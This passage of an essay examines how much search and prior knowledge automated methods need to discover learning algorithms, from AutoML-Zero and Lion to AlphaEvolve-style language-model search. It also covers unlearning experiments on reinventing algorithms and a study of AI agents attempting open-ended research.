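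These tests took very little computation. One processor core got through 2,000 to 10,000 programs a second, partly because the system recognised duplicates and abandoned weak programs early. The largest experiments used 10,000 processes for five days. If every process kept up that rate, each experiment went through between 9 and 43 trillion candidates, or about 43 to 45 bits of blind search.

In a smaller experiment, Real and colleagues generated data with a hidden two-layer neural network and used an evolutionary search to find a program that could reproduce the network's outputs. With a single hidden network, the search produced a program that had the network's weights written into it. With 100 networks that had different weights, no fixed set of weights could match them all, and the search produced a program that learned the weights by backpropagation.

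That took 1,000 processes and at most about 4 trillion candidates, but the researchers had given the search a large hint by fixing the number of instructions in each function and allowing only the operations that a two-layer network needs. The working program used three instructions to predict, drawn from a list of 3 operations, and eight to learn, drawn from a list of 8. The less restricted experiments allowed 58 operations for both. Restricting the operations would by itself make a blind search some 50 billion times shorter, a saving of about 36 bits.

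Graded feedback shortened the search even more. With the short lists, specifying the operations and memory slots of those 11 instructions still takes about 107 bits, not counting the starting values. Many programs do the same job, since the memory slots can be renamed and some steps reordered. But even if a hundred million programs would have worked, a blind search would need about 10^24 tries, hundreds of billions of times more than the evolutionary search made.

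Real and colleagues also measured the effect of feedback directly, by comparing evolution with random search on easier problems. On the task of fitting a straight line, about one random program in 10 million did as well as a standard hand-written method, and evolution was only five times as efficient as random search. On harder tasks, acceptable programs were as rare as one in a trillion, and evolution's advantage was much larger. Random search found no acceptable programs on data from the hidden neural networks.

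Evolution also did well without the short lists. In 13 out of 20 experiments that started from empty programs, it found an algorithm that beat a hand-designed two-layer network on new tasks. The best one reached 84.1 per cent accuracy in the final test on pictures, against 82.2 per cent for the network. It used several techniques that people had already published, including averaging the weights over the course of training.

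People had still designed much of the search. They divided each program into parts for setup, prediction and learning, and they fed it one example at a time. The language could not express convolution, and it had no loops, so evolution would have had to discover each layer of a deep network separately. These were toy problems, and we can infer little from the 4 trillion candidates about how many it would take to find a modern training method.

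### Starting from the best known rule

Three years later, Chen, Liang and colleagues at Google, including three of the four AutoML-Zero researchers, began with a method that already worked. They were searching for an optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into changes in a network's weights. In *Symbolic Discovery of Optimization Algorithms* (2023), they filled the starting population with copies of AdamW, the standard optimiser for large models, and let evolution rewrite it with 45 mathematical functions.

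The change that evolution found is easy to describe. AdamW keeps running averages of each weight's gradient and of that gradient's square. It divides the first average by the square root of the second, so weights whose gradients fluctuate take smaller steps. The evolved program divides an average by the square root of its own square, which leaves only its sign, plus or minus one. Every weight therefore moves by the same amount, apart from a small standard correction that pulls weights towards zero. The researchers named the result Lion. If g is the current gradient and m the running average, the step uses the sign of 0.1g + 0.9m, and the new average is 0.01g + 0.99m.

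Each search generated 200,000 to 300,000 programs but tested only 20,000 to 30,000 of them, because about nine in ten duplicated a program already tested. A test took up to 20 minutes on one of Google's TPU v2 chips. The whole project used about 3,000 chip-days, enough for ten such searches, so it tested perhaps 250,000 programs.

The gap between 250,000 and AutoML-Zero's trillions is not a fair measure of how much knowledge helped, because the two projects were looking for different things and a single Lion test took millions of times as much computation. Chen and colleagues made fairer comparisons. They tested more than 2 million random programs on a task that needed little computation, and the best was still much worse than AdamW, where the evolutionary search began. Evolution starting from AdamW also beat both random search and a search that only adjusted AdamW's numerical constants,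 even though each of these was given four times the computation.

The chips could have performed about 10^22 FLOP in that time at full speed. That is about 300 times the estimate for all the experiments in the transformer paper, but only about a hundredth of the computation in one hominin life. A laboratory can easily use more computation on an automated search for a few lines of code than people used on the experiments behind a much more important design.

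The search also had a problem that human researchers have with tests that use little computing power. The training jobs Lion was meant for could be more than 10,000 times as large as the tests, and in many runs the score on the small tests kept improving while performance on larger ones got worse. Chen and colleagues dealt with this by moving promising programs on to tests that were 10 and then 100 times bigger. Finally, they edited the program by hand, deleting several steps that made no difference and simplifying the rest.

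Lion reduced the computation for training some image models by up to five times, but it showed no significant advantage over AdamW on some large language datasets. *Navigating LLM Valley* (2026), an overview of optimisers, treats it as unsettled whether rules found on small tasks carry over to full-scale training, since they will do so only if the small tasks resemble it in the ways that matter.

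Choosing the language for the search is also difficult. *OPTScientist* (2026) describes the trade-off for optimisers. If candidates can be any code, many don't run or break easily, but if they must fit a narrow template, the search returns variants of known methods. *OPTScientist* uses a special programming language that rules out many invalid combinations while still allowing different mechanisms. Designing such a language supplies knowledge to the search, even if the starting population contains no known optimiser.

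In *disco rl* (Oh, Kemaev and colleagues, 2025), a group at Google DeepMind started from a random rule instead. In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent learns from rewards, and an update rule determines how each experience changes it. The group replaced the hand-written rule with a neural network whose weights were initially random. Many agents used this rule to learn to act in different environments. Their system then calculated how small changes to the rule's weights would affect the agents' success, and adjusted the weights accordingly.

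The first version was trained on 57 Atari games and also worked on two collections of environments absent from its training. Adding those collections to the training produced a second version. In the developers' own tests, the rules matched or beat the best existing ones on several demanding benchmarks, and they improved as the training environments grew in number and variety.

This weakens Byrnes's case that people will go on writing the learning algorithms themselves. People did write the procedure that trained the rule, and they decided that an agent should make predictions and learn from them. But they left the meaning of some predictions open, and the search used these to anticipate events such as large rewards. Counting candidates makes little sense here, because every adjustment changes all the weights at once in a calculated direction. The rule is also not a short design, because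 it consists of a network's weights rather than a few lines of algebra.

### When a language model proposes the changes

Random mutation has no regard for what a line of code is for. A language model has absorbed a great deal of human programming, and its suggestions usually make some sense. AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, puts such a model in the place of mutation. The accounts in *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) and *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) agree on the main steps:

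1. A person writes instructions, supplies a simple program to start from and provides an evaluator, which is code that gives any candidate a score.
2. The system picks some of the better programs found so far and puts them into a prompt.
3. A language model writes a modified program.
4. The system runs the new program and scores it.
5. Good programs go back into the database, and the cycle repeats. To preserve variety, the system can keep separate populations, or keep the best program of each of several types.

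AlphaEvolve's best-known discovery is a way to multiply two 4×4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than applying Volker Strassen's 1969 method twice. Its developers reported that AlphaEvolve needed only thousands of samples from its language model, while FunSearch, an earlier DeepMind system with a weaker model, had used millions. The systems worked on different problems, so this difference does not measure the value of a better model. Switching off parts of AlphaEvolve gave a more direct comparison. On two test problems, its results got worse when only a small language model proposed changes or when the prompt left out background about the problem. Neither test removed all the system's knowledge, because even the small model could program.

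The number of candidates needed has since fallen much further on at least one problem. *ShinkaEvolve* (Lange, Imajuku and Cetin, 2025) describes a similar system, built by the company Sakana AI and applied to mathematics, programming contests and the training of language models, among other tasks. One task was to pack 26 circles into a square to make the sum of their radii as large as possible. The system needed only about 150 candidates to improve on the best known packing, which AlphaEvolve had found shortly before.

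Choosing blindly among 150 candidates supplies about 7 bits of information, while typing out a 50-line program character by character takes over 10,000. Almost all the information in the final program therefore came from the starting code, the language model's knowledge and the scores. In Solomonoff's terms, the model made the conceptual jumps small by giving sensible code a far higher probability than its length would suggest.

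Other groups can reproduce this kind of search. *CodeEvolve* (2025) describes an open version that matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine benchmarks, including when it used language models that anyone can download. It also beat ShinkaEvolve and another open system on six of nine problems when all three had the same budget.

But the count of 150 candidates leaves out the work that produced the knowledge. Training the language model had already taken a great deal of computation, and the training text recorded centuries of earlier searching. People also had to tell the system what to look for. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of mathematicians and scientists using AlphaEvolve, found that experts worked for many months to discover the hidden constraints and the kind of scoring that would lead to valid solutions. Baum expected people to guide automated search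 in this way.

### Can a model reinvent what it has forgotten?

A language model may save thousands of attempts because it can reason about a problem, or because its training text contained something close to the answer. Only the ability to reason would help much with a design that nobody has written down. Researchers have tried to separate these two explanations with two kinds of experiment.

One test gives the model a description of a known discovery and checks whether it can implement it. Programmers hold a public contest to train a small language model, equivalent to GPT-2, in the shortest time. *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (Zhao, Magka and colleagues, 2025) turned 19 of the contest's records into tasks. An AI agent received the previous record's code and had to reproduce the next improvement, either without help or with one of three kinds of hint, ranging from pseudocode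 (a program outline in near-ordinary language) to a description like a short research paper. Even with detailed hints, the agents of mid-2025 struggled to reproduce the improvements, which suggests that they had difficulty turning ideas into working code as well as having the ideas.

That has changed quickly. In 2026 the company Prime Intellect reported that its agents had beaten the human baseline on a version of the same contest, through a large automated search. The agents were looking for any improvement and could try a great many changes, so this was not a repeat of the benchmark, but it makes coding skill a less likely obstacle now.

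The other kind of experiment tries to remove a discovery from a model and then tests whether the model can produce it again. Zhao, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Reinvent Foundational Algorithms?*, did this with 20 famous algorithms and three fairly small models. They trained each model until it mostly stopped giving information about one algorithm. Then they gave it a programming problem that could be solved fast enough only with that algorithm, and let it test code and revise failed attempts. Each model had 128 trials per algorithm at each level of help. The table gives the average percentage of trials that succeeded.

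| Help given | Qwen3-4B-Thinking | Qwen3-4B-Instruct | Gemma-4-12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.1 | 6.6 | 35.2 |
| A general hint about the approach | 38.8 | 13.3 | 40.5 |
| A step-by-step explanation | 72.5 | 46.6 | 73.2 |

For 9 of the 20 algorithms, none of the three models succeeded even once without hints. One of those nine is the Moore vote, a very short method for finding the item that makes up more than half of a list. The program keeps one candidate and a counter. It adds one when the next item matches the candidate, subtracts one when it doesn't, and takes a new candidate when the counter is at zero. The models recovered this algorithm in at most 5.5 per cent of trials when given a general hint, and in 100, 44 and 88 per cent when the steps were spelled out.

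This result is the clearest example of the gap between description and discovery. No success in 128 trials suggests a true success rate below about 2 per cent, so the explanation was worth at least 5 bits to the model that reached 100 per cent. It could have been worth 50 bits, because the experiment does not show whether that model would have found the algorithm in 1,000 trials or never.

Better feedback did not help one of the models recover more algorithms. Comments on failed attempts raised its average success rate from 20.5 per cent to 30.1 per cent when it wrote them itself, and to 36.6 per cent when a stronger model wrote them, but it recovered 10 of the 20 algorithms in all three cases. The comments kept it working for longer on problems it could already solve. A hint about where to look did make new problems solvable.

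Zhao, Luo and colleagues also tried a milder test, which left the models' knowledge intact but stopped them from writing the algorithm's name. Across four models, including two with around 30 billion weights, the success rate fell by an average of 23 percentage points. This suggests that much of what looks like problem-solving is recall triggered by a familiar name. The models still solved 92.5 per cent of the algorithms at least once, so the name was seldom essential.

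Zhao, Luo and colleagues treat the recovery rate as an approximate upper bound on the ability to invent such algorithms, because traces of the forgotten knowledge may remain. The problem also stated how fast the solution had to run, which revealed that a fast method exists. But the forgetting also lowered the Gemma model's average score on a mathematics exam from 82 to 68 per cent, so some failures may come from a weakened model and not from the difficulty of the discovery. The experiment also provides little evidence about the largest models of 2026, which are far more capable than those the team had the resources to retrain 20 times.

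### Research without a quick score

By 2026 AI agents had become very good at improving anything with a fast numerical score. In one of Anthropic's tests, its models try to speed up the code that trains a small language model. The company's own reported figures are a speed-up of about 3 times in May 2025 and about 52 times in April 2026. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) lists other tasks on which developers report that agents beat human experts, such as using a weaker model's answers to train a stronger one. In all of these tasks, a program can check fairly quickly whether a change helped.

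Much of AI research gives no such signal. Somebody has to choose which hypotheses to test, decide what evidence would settle the question and notice when an approach has failed. A few developers have submitted AI-written papers to conferences. One of three papers from a Sakana AI system scored above the acceptance threshold for a workshop in 2025. But peer review is a noisy test. When the NeurIPS conference had two committees judge the same papers, they disagreed on about a quarter of them, and each rejected about half of the papers the other accepted. A developer can also submit many papers and announce only the successes.

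Kirgis and colleagues therefore gave an agent running Anthropic's Opus 4.8 the research questions from two unpublished NeurIPS submissions and asked the original authors to grade the results. The agent could not look up the answers because nobody had published them. For each question, it had six days, $3,000 of language model usage, and money for experiments.

The agents did all the engineering without human help, but the authors clearly rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents' initial ideas were close to the authors' own. However, the agents tested them on small or artificial datasets and presented negative results as findings on too little evidence. Both agents dropped their most ambitious aims within ten hours and never fundamentally changed course afterwards. More computing would not have helped, because each agent left more than half of its 3,000 dollars unspent.

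The agents also had plenty of feedback. They sent their drafts to AI reviewers dozens of times, and the reviewers never recommended acceptance and raised many of the faults that the human authors later found. The agents responded by adding caveats to the text instead of designing a better experiment, so even correct criticism did not lead to a better candidate. A score is most useful to a searcher who can quickly try many changes and keep the ones that help, and six days is too short to carry out many complete research projects.

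Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had done the work and may have favoured their own approach. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the experiments with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in a different software set-up, and found nearly all the same faults. They plan to test more papers with some of the newer models that have appeared since. Agents went quickly from failing at the training contest to beating people at it, so a result from mid-2026 may not hold for long. OpenAI, by contrast, advertised in July 2026 that GPT-5.6 Sol had saved its researchers several weeks by helping to train a smaller model, but Kirgis and colleagues point out that the smaller model's 81-page technical report does not mention this.

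How much this matters for the pace of AI research depends on whether each advance speeds up the next. By Cunningham and colleagues' figures, each doubling of algorithmic efficiency takes about twice as much research effort as the one before. If agents did all the research on a fixed stock of chips, each doubling would let the same chips run about twice as many agents and experiments, so the next doubling would take about as long as the last. With the faster progress that Ho and colleagues estimated, each doubling would need only 1.5 times as much effort as the one before and would take three quarters as long, so progress would keep accelerating until something else ran short.

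Both calculations assume that agents can do every part of the work. If people still have to choose what to try and when to give up, and those choices take a fifth of a project's time, then even instant engineering would make the project at most five times faster.
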